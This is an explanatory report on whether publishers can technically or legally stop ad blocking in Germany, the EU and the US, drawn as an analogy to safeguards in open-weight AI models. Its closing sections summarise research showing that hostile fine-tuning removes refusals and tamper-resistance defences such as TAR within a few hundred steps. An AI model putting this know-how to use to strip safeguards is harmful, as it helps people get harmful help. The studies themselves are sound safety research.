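### Which of these measures could work on downloaded weights?

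Ad-block walls, YouTube's access limits and server-side ad insertion all need a live connection, because they withhold content the user doesn't have yet. Similar methods could work for hosted models but not for downloaded weights, because the user already has the whole model. The developer could supply a program that detects changes to the weights, but users could run the model without it, just as they can leave out a filter.

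Manifest V3, apps and Web Environment Integrity depend on controlling the platform. Similar measures could exist for open weights, but the developer would need help because people often run these models with open-source programs that the developer didn't write. The makers of those programs, or of the operating systems and chips underneath, would have to refuse to run altered models. If even one good program ran any model, users could switch to it, as people who dislike Chrome's rules can switch to Firefox. Proof of what a device is running could matter more if developers kept the weights encrypted and released the key only to approved hardware, but then people could no longer download the weights and use them as they liked.

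Disguise is the only one of these measures that can be built into the model file and needs no help from anyone else. A developer could try to bind a safeguard so closely to the rest of a model that nobody can remove it cleanly. But when Adblock Plus found the flaw in Facebook's disguise, Facebook changed its pages and got past the blocker again. The developer of an open-weight model can't update copies that people have already downloaded, and anyone who wants to remove the safeguard can study the same file for as long as they like. The disguise would have to work without ever being updated. Publishers didn't produce one that did, although they had less reason to try, since they could update theirs.

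## Can publishers forbid ad blocking under German and EU law?

Several publishers in Germany have asked the courts to stop ad blockers. Digiday counts more than seven lawsuits by media owners against eyeo, the Cologne company behind Adblock Plus, between 2015 and 2019. Axel Springer, the publisher of Bild, has been fighting eyeo in court for more than a decade. In 2018 it lost a competition-law case at the Federal Court of Justice (Bundesgerichtshof), Germany's highest civil court. It then sued under copyright law, and that case is still undecided.

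### The competition case

German law lets businesses take each other's customers and revenue, but it forbids the targeted obstruction of a competitor. Springer argued that Adblock Plus did this by removing the advertising that funded Springer's free articles. It also objected to the whitelist run by eyeo, the company behind Adblock Plus, which lets listed ads through. Smaller companies could join the list free, but larger ones had to pay eyeo to have their ads unblocked. According to Digiday, eyeo typically took 30 per cent of the revenue from those ads, though publishers said this was negotiable.

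The Federal Court ruled for eyeo on 19 April 2018. Universität Potsdam's *Schwerpunktklausur SPB III* (2020), a law exam based on the case, reproduces much of the judgment. The court did not accept that eyeo intended to destroy Springer's business. It reasoned that an ad blocker is useless without websites to visit, and that publishers could still earn money from ads on the whitelist. eyeo's whitelisting fees reduced that income, but they also showed that the company was pursuing its own commercial interests, which competition law allows.

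The court also found that eyeo had not interfered directly with Springer's pages, because readers decide for themselves whether to install and run the software. Springer argued that eyeo alone chose which ads went on the filter lists, and that 99 per cent of users kept the default settings. The court said that even if this were true, eyeo only supplied the product, and the decision to use it was the user's alone. This is a rather formal idea of choice, since hardly any users know what rules their ad blocker follows. But it meant that, under competition law, the toolmaker was not responsible for its users' decisions.

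The judgment was narrower than eyeo's claim that the court had upheld "the right every internet citizen possesses to block unwanted advertising online", quoted in DW's *Top German court rules online ad blockers legal* (2018). The court weighed Springer's press freedom, both companies' freedom to do business, and readers' interest in avoiding intrusive ads. It observed that nobody forces advertising on people who choose to visit a free, ad-funded newspaper, so they are not entitled to expect it without the ads. But Springer had no right to readers' attention if it took no technical measures against ad blockers. It could charge for its articles or shut out ad-block users, and the lower court had found that it already had the means to do so. Springer bore the risk that neither option would be profitable, because competition law does not exist to preserve established business models.

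Springer also argued that ad blocking was destroying free, ad-funded journalism in general. The court saw no sign that such journalism would disappear from the market.

The ruling therefore depended partly on publishers being able to defend themselves. The court did not have to consider an ad blocker that circumvents those defences, because the lower court had made no finding that Adblock Plus did. Many ad blockers do circumvent them, as the contest over detection scripts showed. Whether they do matters more under US law.

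Paid whitelisting had been the weakest part of eyeo's case. In 2016 the appeal court in Cologne accepted ad blocking itself, but held that charging advertisers to get past the block was an aggressive commercial practice. It was the only German court to object to the whitelist, according to eyeo's law firm, CMS (2018). A practice is aggressive in this sense if a business uses a position of power to pressure others in a way that seriously limits their ability to make an informed decision. The Federal Court held that eyeo had not done this to advertisers.

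In *Adblocker Urteil*, the German newspaper publishers' association (BDZV) complained that the makers of ad blockers would now do the advertising business while media companies did all the work. Springer announced a constitutional complaint. The Federal Constitutional Court later dismissed a complaint from a large German online newspaper against an earlier ad-blocker ruling, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory. Publishers still had one possible challenge. In a case that other media companies had brought in Munich, the Bundesgerichtshof (2019) did not settle whether eyeo's whitelist broke cartel law, which restricts what companies that dominate a market may do.

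### Springer's copyright claim

In the competition case, eyeo's defence was stronger because readers chose to block the ads themselves. Copyright law gave Springer a way around that defence, since a reader who alters a protected work without permission may be infringing, and whoever supplied the means may share the liability.

Springer sued in Hamburg in 2019. Its head of media law, Claas-Hendrik Soehring, said that ad blockers "change the programming codes of websites", according to PPC Land's *Axel Springer is suing again Adblock Plus, now for copyright violation*. Springer argued that a modern web page contains instructions that control the browser, so the whole page is a computer program. Under the EU's 2009 Software Directive, which German law follows, the owner of a program has the exclusive right to copy and alter it.

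An ad blocker leaves the files on Springer's server unchanged but affects the structures that the browser builds from them in the reader's memory, such as the DOM (the internal tree of the page's parts). Springer argued that these structures were its program in another form, so anyone who changed them was altering the program. It also argued that readers who used an ad blocker had no permission to load the page into memory, and that the page's visible design was a protected work in its own right.

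Hamburg's regional court dismissed the case in January 2022. Härting's *Ad blockers do not violate copyright law* reports that the city's appeal court did the same on 24 August 2023. The appeal court did not decide whether a web page is a program, because it thought Springer would lose either way. In the court's view, Springer had agreed to let readers' browsers load its pages when it put them on the open web, and it had not shown that their design qualified for protection.

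The remaining claim was that ad blocking alters the program. The appeal court held that a person alters a program only by changing its substance, and that influencing how it runs through outside commands is not enough. An ad blocker leaves the files Springer sends unchanged, but makes the browser calculate different temporary structures from them. The court regarded these structures as intermediate results of running the program, not as copies or translations of it, partly because nobody could translate them back into Springer's code. In 2016 a faulty filter rule had also hidden some editorial content on one of Springer's sites, but this did not change the court's conclusion.

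On this view, using an ad blocker is much like changing a browser setting. The same distinction would be less helpful to someone who fine-tunes an AI model, because fine-tuning changes the weights themselves.

### Sony v Datel

Meanwhile, a case about video games had raised almost the same question at the EU's highest court. Datel sold Action Replay, software for Sony's handheld PlayStation Portable console. The racing game *MotorStorm: Arctic Edge* limited players' use of a speed boost and required them to earn points to unlock some of the drivers. Action Replay removed these restrictions. It ran alongside the game and did not change the game's code, but it did change variables, the values the game kept in the console's memory while running.

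A game might store a player's remaining boost as a variable. If another program keeps resetting that variable, the boost never runs out, even though the game's own instructions haven't changed. Sony argued that players who did this were altering its program. Germany's Federal Court asked the EU court whether the Software Directive protected such variables.

The Court of Justice of the European Union answered no in *Sony Computer Entertainment Europe* (2024). The directive protects the "expression" of a program, which includes its source code, the text a programmer writes, and its object code, the version a processor can run. Either is enough to reproduce the program. It does not protect what the program does or the parts through which people use its features. According to the court, the directive is meant to stop people from cheaply copying programs that cost a lot to develop, without giving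 the first developer a monopoly over the ideas in them. Datel's changes to the variables did not allow anyone to recreate Sony's game, and they worked only while the player was running the original.

The EU court's finding that the variables were outside the directive's protection helped eyeo, but it did not decide the ad-blocking case. The Federal Court had also asked what counts as altering a program. The EU court did not need to answer that question after its finding on the variables, so it did not endorse Hamburg's view that only changes to a program's substance count. It also limited its ruling to data that does not allow anyone to recreate the program. Springer could still argue that ad blockers change code rather than data.

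### What the Federal Court decided in 2025

The Federal Court (Bundesgerichtshof) waited for the EU ruling before dealing with Springer's appeal, as heise's *Axel Springer vs. Adblock Plus* reported. The court decided the Sony and Springer cases on 31 July 2025. Sony lost because Datel's software did not change the game's code. In Springer's case, the court's *Werbeblocker IV* (2025) set aside part of the Hamburg ruling and ordered a new hearing.

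The court found that Hamburg's reasons were not good enough to rule out an infringement, but it did not declare ad blocking unlawful. Some people still took the ruling as a defeat for ad blocking. TCI Law's *Ad‑blockers infringing, cheat software not* describes it that way in its title, though the article itself is more careful.

It considered only the claim about altering the program, because the Hamburg court had allowed a further appeal on that part alone. Springer can therefore no longer pursue its arguments about the first loading of the page into memory and about the page's design.

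The Federal Court agreed that the Hamburg court did not necessarily have to decide whether a web page is a program. A court may assume that copyright protects something and then dismiss the case because the defendant did not infringe it. But it may need to say exactly what it assumes is protected, since otherwise it cannot tell whether the defendant interfered with it. The Hamburg court had treated the HTML file as the protected program without identifying the code in it.

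The Hamburg court also seemed to contradict itself. It had held that Adblock Plus affected only how the program ran, but it had also found that Adblock Plus blocked or overwrote some of Springer's commands and, when hiding elements, actively and directly changed a page's code in the browser.

The Hamburg court also failed to address Springer's argument about bytecode. Many programs reach the processor as object code, but some languages have an intermediate stage. A Java compiler, for instance, produces bytecode, which is a set of instructions for a virtual machine, software that behaves like a computer. The virtual machine translates the bytecode into instructions for the real processor shortly before they run. Springer argued that a browser is a virtual machine and that its web pages control the browser through bytecode. If so, Springer's program still exists as code in the memory of the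 reader's computer, and an ad blocker that suppresses commands there changes the program itself.

The Federal Court said only that it could not rule out Springer's argument, because the Hamburg court had not addressed it. TCI Law points out that Springer's argument could extend copyright to code that no programmer wrote directly, because other code generated it.

The bytecode argument fits a page's scripts, which browsers compile into bytecode, better than it fits the DOM and the style structures. Those are more like descriptions of the page, and Springer will have to show that they contain instructions, as it claims. When an ad blocker blocks a request, the only part of Springer's program it could be altering is the command to fetch the ad.

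### What Hamburg still has to settle

The Hamburg court must first decide whether Springer's pages contain or generate code that copyright protects. Under the test from Sony v Datel, the code must allow someone to reproduce or recreate the program, reflect its author's own intellectual creation, and consist of instructions for the computer. The court earlier found that nobody could translate the browser's structures back into Springer's code, which would count against Springer if the court repeated it. But that finding was about the DOM and similar structures, and the court has yet to examine the bytecode.

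Springer also says that its case differs from Datel's because an ad blocker stops Springer's program from running as written. Sony's game still ran as written, only with different numbers. Wolters Kluwer's *What is a computer program anyway?* concludes from the two cases that the result may depend on technical details, even though the law's wording appears technology-neutral.

If there is protected code, the court has to decide whether Adblock Plus alters it or produces an altered copy. It must also check that Springer holds the exclusive rights. Eyeo argues in *German court decision* that many of the ad scripts on Springer's pages are open source or belong to companies such as Google.

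Even an alteration may be lawful if Springer agreed to it. *To block or not to block, that is the question*, a post on the intellectual property blog IPKat, asks whether a publisher that makes a site freely accessible consents to all the copying needed to display it, even when an ad blocker changes the result. In 2017, the appeal court in Munich treated loading a freely accessible page with an ad blocker running as a permitted use, according to slides published by the Gesellschaft für Informatik, a German computing society. Consent would be harder to infer where a site has an ad-block wall.

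Two statutory exceptions might also help eyeo. One lets people do what is necessary to use a program for its intended purpose, and whether it applies may depend largely on whether the purpose of a news page includes showing ads. The other covers temporary copies made during a technical process, such as those a browser makes and soon discards.

Finally, the court would have to decide whether eyeo is responsible for any infringement. Readers run the software on their own devices, so Springer needs to show that eyeo infringed Springer's copyright jointly with them or helped them infringe it. The court in the competition case relied heavily on readers' free decision to use the software, but copyright law has its own rules on who is liable for helping.

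The Hamburg court appears not to have issued a new ruling by early December 2026. Springer would have to succeed on almost all of these points to defeat eyeo.

### What the parties say is at stake

Springer presents the case as a defence of software in general. Its lawyers, Lubberger Lehment, say the case will determine whether others can manipulate cloud-based programs, such as games and business software, "at will". They also describe it as a matter of "freedom of information without paywalls", according to PPC Land's *German court revives ad blocker lawsuit against Adblock Plus*. In 2018 the Federal Court told Springer that charging readers was an option, but Springer evidently hopes not to rely on that.

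According to eyeo, Springer's argument would mean that people infringe copyright when they enlarge the text on a page, block trackers or control what their children see online. Eyeo says the first Hamburg court was similarly concerned that ordinary browser functions, such as blocking pop-ups, would require the website owner's consent. It describes the 2025 judgment as a matter of technicalities, and says the Hamburg courts now need to make it absolutely clear that nothing in a browser's display of a page is a protected program. Eyeo reads too much into the judgment, which left that question open.

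Mozilla sided with eyeo. Its *Is Germany on the Brink of Banning Ad Blockers?* (2025) compares ad blocking to throwing away an unwanted insert before reading the newspaper. Mozilla worries that a ban could also affect extensions that improve accessibility or protect privacy, and it warns that a browser that ran any code it received would be extraordinarily dangerous. Citizen Lab has traced spyware to online ads, which lends some support to that warning. Mozilla also fears that Germany could become the second country, after China, to ban ad blockers.

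Both sides describe the broadest ruling they can imagine. Even if Springer wins, a court could treat enlarging text as part of the intended use of a page, or find that publishers consent to it. If Springer loses, software companies will still have copyright in their source code and can sue people who copy it.

Springer has also asked for a fairly narrow order, which would stop eyeo from offering software that suppresses ads on five Springer sites when people in Germany visit them. In principle, eyeo could comply by exempting those sites, though other publishers would probably then demand the same treatment. Because Adblock Plus is free software, other people can distribute their own versions. A judgment against eyeo would not automatically bind them, and Springer might have to find and sue each one.

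### Does detecting an ad blocker break EU privacy rules?

In 2018 the Federal Court expected publishers to defend themselves by shutting out readers who block ads, which requires detecting those readers. The Free Software Foundation Europe (FSFE) campaigns for users' control over their software. Its *Legal Corner* argues that detecting ad blockers breaks EU law, and criticises the 2023 Hamburg ruling for leaving Springer free to exclude people who use them.

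The argument relies on Article 5(3) of the ePrivacy Directive, the rule behind cookie banners. A website must get a person's consent before it stores information on their device or accesses information already there. FSFE says this covers scripts that check for an ad blocker. If FSFE is right, many sites may have broken the rule. Most of the detecting sites that Zhu and colleagues checked detected ad blockers silently, and it is hard to see how their readers could have consented unless a general cookie notice covered the check.

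FSFE cites no court decision that supports its reading, and says that a ruling from the EU Court of Justice would be useful. A publisher could argue that a script that checks bait placed on the page is examining the publisher's own page, not information stored on the reader's device. The directive also exempts what is strictly necessary to provide an online service that the user has explicitly requested, and a publisher could say that its service is an article with ads. A site might also avoid the problem by checking its own server records to see whether a reader's browser had requested the ads.

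Even on FSFE's reading, ad-block walls would not necessarily be illegal. A publisher could ask for permission before checking for an ad blocker. The dispute would then be over whether it could withhold the article from readers who refused.

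## Can publishers forbid ad blocking under US law?

No American publisher seems to have sued the maker of an ad blocker and taken the case to judgment, as Springer has done with eyeo in Germany. Most of the relevant US law comes from disputes over other products, such as antivirus software, printer cartridges and video recorders. Those cases generally favor ad blockers, but they offer less support to a blocker that gets past a publisher's wall, or to a company that blocks other people's ads while selling its own. In November 2026, The New York Times and three other newspapers accused the browser company Brave of doing both.

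### Immunity for makers of blocking software

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act is best known for protecting websites from liability for what their users post. Section 230(c)(2)(B) also protects companies from liability for giving people the technical means to restrict access to material that the company or its users consider obscene, violent, harassing or "otherwise objectionable". An ad blocker lets readers block material they object to, so its maker could plausibly claim this immunity.

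The leading case is *Zango, Inc. v. Kaspersky Lab, Inc* (2009), decided by the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states. According to the court's opinion, Zango offered videos, games and music to people who agreed to view advertisements while they browsed. An ad-funded newspaper makes much the same bargain with its readers. Kaspersky's security software blocked Zango's programs as potentially malicious. Zango sued for interference with its contracts, trade libel, unjust enrichment and a breach of Washington state's consumer protection law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Federal Court Dismisses Suit by Alleged Malware Vendor* (2007).

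Section 230 defeated all of these claims. Kaspersky first had to show that it provided an "interactive computer service", which sounds more like a website than a program on someone's computer. The law firm Mitchell Silberberg & Knupp says the court accepted this because customers' software fetched updates from Kaspersky's servers. Zango objected that any program with online updates would then be immune, and the court replied that only filtering software was immune. Ad blockers are also filtering software, and they fetch their filter lists from servers in the same way. The trial court's order, the Western District of Washington's *Zango Inc v. Kaspersky Lab Inc*, also quotes one of the law's stated aims, to encourage technologies that "maximize user control over what information is received", a description that fits ad blocking rather well.

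Ten years later the same appeals court, the Ninth Circuit, narrowed the immunity in *Enigma Software v. Malwarebytes* (2019). Malwarebytes, a security company, had started warning customers that programs from its competitor Enigma were potentially unwanted. The court held that "otherwise objectionable" does not cover software that a company objects to for anticompetitive reasons. Enigma had plausibly alleged such reasons, so its case could go ahead. The Supreme Court declined to review the decision in 2020, although Justice Clarence Thomas wrote that courts had been reading section 230 too broadly.

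After *Enigma*, an ad blocker's Section 230 immunity probably depends on who makes the blocker. The volunteers who maintain a filter list don't compete with newspapers for advertising money. But eyeo charges large companies to let their ads through, and Brave sells ads itself, so a publisher could argue that both block ads to win business. Section 230 also excludes intellectual property claims, so it offers no defence against a copyright suit.

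Someone who distributes an AI model with its refusals removed would struggle to claim this immunity, because it protects tools that restrict access to objectionable material, and removing refusals increases that access. The maker of a safety filter that runs beside a model would have a better claim.

### Admiral's demand to EasyList

Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), passed in 1998, is the main US anti-circumvention law. It forbids bypassing a technical measure that controls access to a copyrighted work, and separately forbids supplying tools for doing so. In 2017 Admiral, a company that sells publishers software for dealing with ad-block users, tried to apply the law to a single entry in a filter list.

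Admiral's system loaded some of its code from functionalclam.com, a domain that EasyList's maintainers had added to its blocking rules. In July someone using a newly registered account called "dmcahelper" objected on GitHub, the site where volunteers maintain the list. According to *Ad blocking is under attack*, a blog post by the ad blocker maker AdGuard, the user threatened to disrupt the file or the whole project, but nobody took the threat seriously. On 1 August Admiral sent GitHub a formal notice.

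Admiral (2017) later published the notice. Admiral argued that visitors had to meet a publisher's terms before they could reach its articles, and that the code on functionalclam.com helped enforce this. Blocking the domain would therefore, it said, "avoid, bypass, remove, deactivate, or impair" a control on access, which is how section 1201 defines circumvention. Admiral wanted the maintainers to delete the domain from EasyList and not replace it with another way around the system. It did not ask GitHub to take down EasyList.

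IBTimes UK's *Ad blocking 'under attack' after DMCA notice used to unfilter website domain* reports that GitHub forwarded the notice and that the domain was removed from the list on 10 August with the comment "Removed due to DMCA takedown request". Techdirt's *How The DMCA's Digital Locks Provision* reports that the maintainers said the domain didn't belong on EasyList anyway, because it served only tools against ad blocking, so the removal didn't quite concede the legal claim.

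Plagiarism Today explains that Admiral mixed up two parts of the DMCA in its demand. Under section 512, a host can protect itself from liability by removing infringing material when it receives a notice. But a domain name isn't a copy of an article. Admiral was complaining about circumvention, which falls under section 1201, and that section has no takedown procedure. GitHub had chosen to accept such complaints through the same process, so Admiral could get a result without persuading a judge that its system was an access control.

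The result was also incomplete, because another list, BarbBlock, soon appeared solely to block sites that had used DMCA takedowns to get off other lists. Its first entry was functionalclam.com. BarbBlock's makers call such takedowns "categorically invalid", which is too sweeping if it means that no filter rule could ever break section 1201. Their claim that takedowns can intimidate small open-source projects into complying is stronger.

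### When is bypassing a control unlawful?

Admiral never had to prove its case, but three appeals court decisions suggest how a court might approach it.

Chamberlain made garage door openers whose software responded only to remotes that sent the right changing code. Skylink sold a universal remote that bypassed this check. In *Chamberlain v Skylink* (2004), the Federal Circuit held that bypassing an access control violates section 1201 only if it has a reasonable connection to copyright infringement. Skylink won because homeowners who had bought an opener were entitled to use its software. The court feared that without this requirement, a company could put a trivial lock on almost any product and use copyright law to shut out competitors.

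Lexmark made printers that worked only if the chip on the cartridge completed a secret exchange with the printer, and Static Control sold chips that imitated the exchange. In *Lexmark v Static Control* (2004), the Sixth Circuit held that the exchange did not control access to the printer's software in the sense the law requires, because anyone who owned the printer could read that software directly from its memory. The court compared the exchange to a lock on the back door of a house whose front door has no lock.

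The closest case to an ad-block wall is *MDY v Blizzard* (2010). Players of the online game *World of Warcraft* had Blizzard's software on their own computers but needed to connect to its servers to play. A program called Warden checked their computers for bots, which play the game automatically, and Blizzard could cut off anyone who used one. MDY sold a bot that evaded Warden. The Ninth Circuit held that MDY had broken section 1201 because Warden controlled access to the live game world, which depended on the server. Warden did not control access to the game's code or its individual images and sounds, since players already had these on their disks and could open them without passing the check. The court openly disagreed with the Federal Circuit and did not require any connection to infringement.

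On this reasoning, an ad-blocker detector's legal status depends a good deal on whether the site has already sent the article when the detector runs. If a site sends the whole article and then covers it, as Wired did, readers already have it, much as Blizzard's players had the images on their disks. If the site keeps the article on its server until the browser passes a check, the check looks more like Warden. The technical measures that worked best for publishers may also have the strongest legal protection.

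To win against a toolmaker under Section 1201, a publisher would have to prove that the tool was designed mainly for circumvention, that it has little other commercial use, or that its seller markets it for circumvention. A general ad blocker has an obvious other purpose, blocking ads, but a filter list written only to defeat ad-blocker detectors does not. The law also covers a "part" of a product, so a publisher might be able to target only a few rules, as Admiral did.

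Ad blockers would do better under the Federal Circuit's approach, because reading an article without its ads doesn't obviously infringe copyright. But a court might be less sympathetic to readers who got past an ad-block wall than to Chamberlain's customers, who owned their garage door openers. The readers wouldn't own the articles, which the publisher had refused to send them.

It is harder to say whether a model's trained refusal could count as a lock. In *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, Henderson and Lemley (2024) expect the DMCA to give model makers only limited help.

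### Automatic ad skipping

Publishers would not need a lock if skipping ads infringed copyright. The television network Fox argued something similar in 2012 against Dish, a satellite TV company. Dish's recorder could automatically save the main networks' evening programmes, and from the next day a feature called AutoHop let viewers skip the ads in most of them. Dish's staff marked where each ad break began and ended.

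In *Fox v Dish* (2013), the Ninth Circuit refused to order Dish to stop offering its ad-skipping recording service while the case went on. It held that viewers, not Dish, made the recordings, and that recording a programme at home to watch later was probably fair use, the exception that allows some copying without permission. The Supreme Court had said the same about Sony's Betamax video recorder in 1984. Skipping the ads made no difference, because Fox owned the copyright in its programmes but not in the commercials. Fox might well lose advertising revenue, but the court did not regard that loss as harm to Fox's copyright. The trial court thought Dish probably did infringe when it made its own copies to check that the skipping worked.

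Fox and Dish settled in 2016, and Dish agreed not to offer AutoHop on Fox's programmes until seven days after they aired. Fox got through negotiation some of what it had failed to get in court. Dish needed Fox's permission to carry its channels, but the maker of an ad blocker doesn't need anything from a newspaper.

Readers with ad blockers seem to have an even simpler defence than Dish's viewers, since the publisher sends them the page and they needn't record anything. A publisher could still argue that readers create an unauthorised version of the page by removing parts of it, but an earlier Ninth Circuit case, *Galoob v Nintendo* (1992), makes that argument difficult. It concerned the Game Genie, a device that gave players extra lives and other advantages by changing values as a game ran. The court held that the altered display was not a new work based on Nintendo's, partly because it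 had no concrete or permanent form. The EU's highest court reached a similar result in the Datel case in 2024, but for different reasons.

A publisher can also forbid ad blocking in its terms of use. But *MDY* held that breaking a game's rules isn't copyright infringement unless the player also does something that copyright reserves to the owner, such as copying the game. A reader who ignores a ban on ad blockers has at most broken a contract, if the reader agreed to one, and a publisher would gain little from suing its readers one by one.

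### Liability for what users do

Copyright owners usually prefer to sue one company rather than thousands of its customers. The U.S. Supreme Court made that considerably harder in *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment* (2026). Cox provides internet access to about six million subscribers. Over roughly two years, a firm working for Sony and other music companies sent Cox 163,148 notices linking its subscribers' addresses to illegal file sharing. Cox cut off only 32 subscribers for infringement in that period, but hundreds of thousands for not paying their bills. A jury held Cox liable and awarded the music companies $1 billion.

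The Supreme Court ruled for Cox on 25 March 2026. It held that a company is liable for contributing to its users' copyright infringement only if it intended them to use its service to infringe. A copyright owner can prove that intent by showing that the company actively encouraged infringement or supplied a service with no substantial lawful use. A company is not liable merely because it knew that some customers infringed and did too little about it.

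All nine justices agreed that Cox should win, but two would have decided the case on narrower grounds. Justice Sonia Sotomayor argued for keeping an older test based on whether a company materially contributed to infringement, according to AIPLA's *Supreme Court Issues Unanimous Decision in Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music* (2026). According to Ochoa's *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law* (2026), the majority seems to have rejected that test when a company also knows about the infringement.

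*Cox* gives ad blockers limited protection. If blocking ads doesn't infringe copyright, the makers of ad blockers don't need the decision. If a court found that it did, an ad blocker would look like a product made and advertised for infringement. The ruling gives more protection to companies that supply general-purpose products, such as a browser that can run any extension. The justices also did not change the separate rule of vicarious liability, which can apply to a company that profits directly from infringement it has the power to supervise.

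### What the newspapers want from Brave

Brave runs a search engine and makes a browser that blocks ads by default. On 2 November 2026, the New York Times sued it in federal court in Manhattan. Three other papers, the Chicago Tribune, the Orlando Sentinel and the New York Daily News, filed their own case there the same day, according to Katz (2026) in *New York Times, Chicago Tribune Sue Tech Company Brave*.

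Most of the dispute is about AI rather than ads. Brave copies web pages into a search index and charges other companies to use it. Both complaints name Anthropic, Perplexity, Mistral, xAI and Cohere as customers (Stanciuc, 2026, *New York Times and three other US papers sue Brave*). These customers, whom the newspapers are not suing, pay $5 for 1,000 searches (Novaknown, 2026, *New York Times Sues Brave Over Selling Its Articles to AI Companies*). When the Times tested the service with one of its own articles, it got back 1,291 of the 1,295 words. Brave's own AI answers also reproduced more than 1,200 words of a Chicago Tribune article.

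*New York Times and three papers sue Brave over AI answers* (Rijo, 2026) gives the fullest account of the legal claims. Three of the claims allege copyright infringement by Brave, its users and its AI customers, and do not depend on Brave's ad blocking. A fourth, under section 1201, concerns a browser setting that gets readers past paywalls. It could also matter to ad-block walls, because a court may have to decide when withholding an article from a browser counts as controlling access to it. The case is in New York, so neither the Ninth Circuit's answer nor the Federal Circuit's would bind the judge.

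In the fifth claim, the one about ads, the newspapers accuse Brave of unjust enrichment because it blocks their ads and sells its own. Rijo reports that this claim appears in both complaints and that the newspapers present it as independent of any copying. Stanciuc lists it only for the three smaller papers and, citing the legal news service MLex, describes the Times's claims as copyright and DMCA claims. Rijo's account is probably more reliable, because he quotes from both complaints.

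Under New York law, the newspapers have to show that Brave gained at their expense and that it would be unfair to let it keep the money. They have good reason to insist that their claim isn't about copying, since federal copyright law overrides state claims that are copyright claims in substance. But this may expose them to section 230 immunity, which has an exception for intellectual property claims. The less their claim resembles copyright, the less they can rely on that exception. In *Zango*, the immunity defeated a claim for unjust enrichment. The newspapers would presumably cite *Enigma* and argue that Brave blocks their ads because it competes with them for advertisers. Neither decision is binding in New York.

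### Blocking ads and selling your own

In April 2016, soon after the Brave browser appeared, 17 members of the Newspaper Association of America, including the Times, sent Brave a letter calling its business plan "blatantly illegal", according to cryptonewz's *Bitcoin Browser Brave Draws Fire from Major News Publishers* (2016). Brave planned to replace publishers' ads with its own and share the proceeds with publishers and readers. It replied that a browser acts on its user's behalf and is free to block or rearrange what a website sends.

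That is a good defence of blocking but a less complete defence of substitution, where the company also earns money from the attention that the newspaper's article attracted. When a reader uses uBlock Origin, the Times loses some revenue, but nobody else collects it. With Brave, the newspapers can claim that the money the company earns should have been theirs.

The newspapers may still find it hard to show that Brave's ad money came from them. Brave's ads have mostly appeared in places such as notifications, new tabs and its own search results, not where it blocks ads on publishers' pages. An advertiser who buys a notification from Brave might never have bought space in the Times. Older cases are not encouraging for publishers either. In 2003 two federal trial courts rejected copyright claims by U-Haul and Wells Fargo against WhenU, whose software opened its own ads over their websites. That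 may help explain why the newspapers chose unjust enrichment for this part of their case.

Brave had not responded in court when Rijo wrote on 3 November, and its known arguments are about search. According to Novaknown, it said in 2023 that it had the right to charge for "the output of its search engine" and that using page content was a normal feature of search engines. It has made a similar argument against News Corp, which owns the Wall Street Journal. Brave sued first, in March 2025, after News Corp accused it of "scraping" its websites (Reuters, *News Corp sued by Brave Software, a Google search engine rival*, 2025). It asked a court to declare its indexing and summaries fair use (Bloomberg Law, *News Corp., Dow Jones Sued by Browser Seeking to Avoid IP Claims*, 2026). News Corp countersued in July 2026 over what it called "flagrant theft" (Stempel, 2026). Fair use is a defence to copyright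 infringement, so even a complete victory for Brave on fair use would leave the advertising claim undecided.

The newspapers want the revenue Brave earned while blocking their ads, and a court order to stop the conduct they complain of. If they win only on this claim, Brave might be able to comply by giving up its own advertising while continuing to block theirs. The volunteers who maintain EasyList would have no such revenue to hand over.

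## Can developers make safeguards in open weights hard to remove?

A safeguard in an open-weight model has to keep working without updates, whereas publishers could keep changing how they disguised ads. Researchers have proposed several defences, and some developers now use them in released models. But the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes their effectiveness against real attackers as uncertain, partly because it is still hard to test how much a safeguard can withstand.

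Developers apply most of these defences after a model has acquired its knowledge, either training it to resist later changes or trying to make it forget dangerous material. They can instead leave that material out of the training text. In tests so far, this protection has lasted far longer, but it covers fewer kinds of harm.

### How long do safeguards last?

Researchers usually measure tamper resistance by how much additional training a safeguard survives. In each training step, a computer runs a small batch of examples through the model and adjusts the weights slightly, so a safeguard that survives more steps takes more time and computing power to remove.

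Inventors of a defence often report that it survives training on thousands or tens of thousands of examples. But Casper and colleagues write that in outside tests, leading methods have repeatedly failed within dozens of training steps, and that the best result they know of is around several hundred. The gap is smaller than it looks because a step usually covers several examples. At 16 examples per step, 300 steps would cover 4,800. There still seems to be a real gap, and one likely reason is that inventors train their defences against a narrow range of attacks, so a defence that stops one kind can fail against another.

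Several hundred steps is also very little work. Casper and colleagues point out that even if a model resisted thousands of steps, running them might take only minutes and cost tens of dollars.

### Training a model to resist changes

To protect a model's refusals, a developer can repeatedly simulate an attempt to remove them during training, each time adjusting the weights so that the same attempt would achieve less. After enough rounds, further training should move the model towards harmful behaviour only slowly. A method called TAR works roughly like this, and there are many variations on the idea.

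Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) used a common set of tests on such defences in *TamperBench*. The 21 models they tested were fairly small, with at most 8 billion weights, although the University of Waterloo called them leading models when it announced that researchers had defeated their safeguards. Five were versions of a single Llama model to which other researchers had added defences. The team also tried two larger models, with 32 billion and 70 billion weights, and found them no harder to alter.

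The researchers scored each altered model from 0 to 1 according to whether it complied with harmful requests and how specific and convincing its replies were. They counted only alterations that lowered the model's score on a test of general knowledge and reasoning by no more than a tenth. Without that limit, they would have counted some models that complied with almost any request but had lost most of their ability, which would make them much less useful to a criminal.

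All 21 models reached a harmfulness score above 0.74. Among the five with added defences, the TAR version did best. Its highest harmfulness score was about 0.76, compared with 0.88 for the same model without a defence. But even before any tampering, the defence lowered the model's score on the general test from about 45 per cent to about 18 per cent. Some of the lost marks were for answers in the wrong format, but most were for wrong answers.

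Hossain and colleagues applied seven defences to three models. Two of the defences reduced the Llama models' general capability scores to between 7 and 9 per cent, which is no better than guessing, and tampering still made those models harmful. Four others barely changed the results of hostile fine-tuning on the two models that had already been through safety training or other post-training.

The defences did better against weaker attacks. When the team tuned one of them, Booster, against an attack limited to 64 steps, it cut one model's harmfulness score from 0.56 to 0.07, but another's only to 0.41. The tuned version was still largely ineffective against a full-strength attack. One of the defences somewhat reduced the accidental damage that ordinary fine-tuning does to refusals, so this kind of defence may be more useful for that purpose.

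### Making a model forget

A model that refuses to answer a question may still contain the information needed to answer it. Unlearning is meant to remove that information, so that the model can't answer even if someone disables its refusals.

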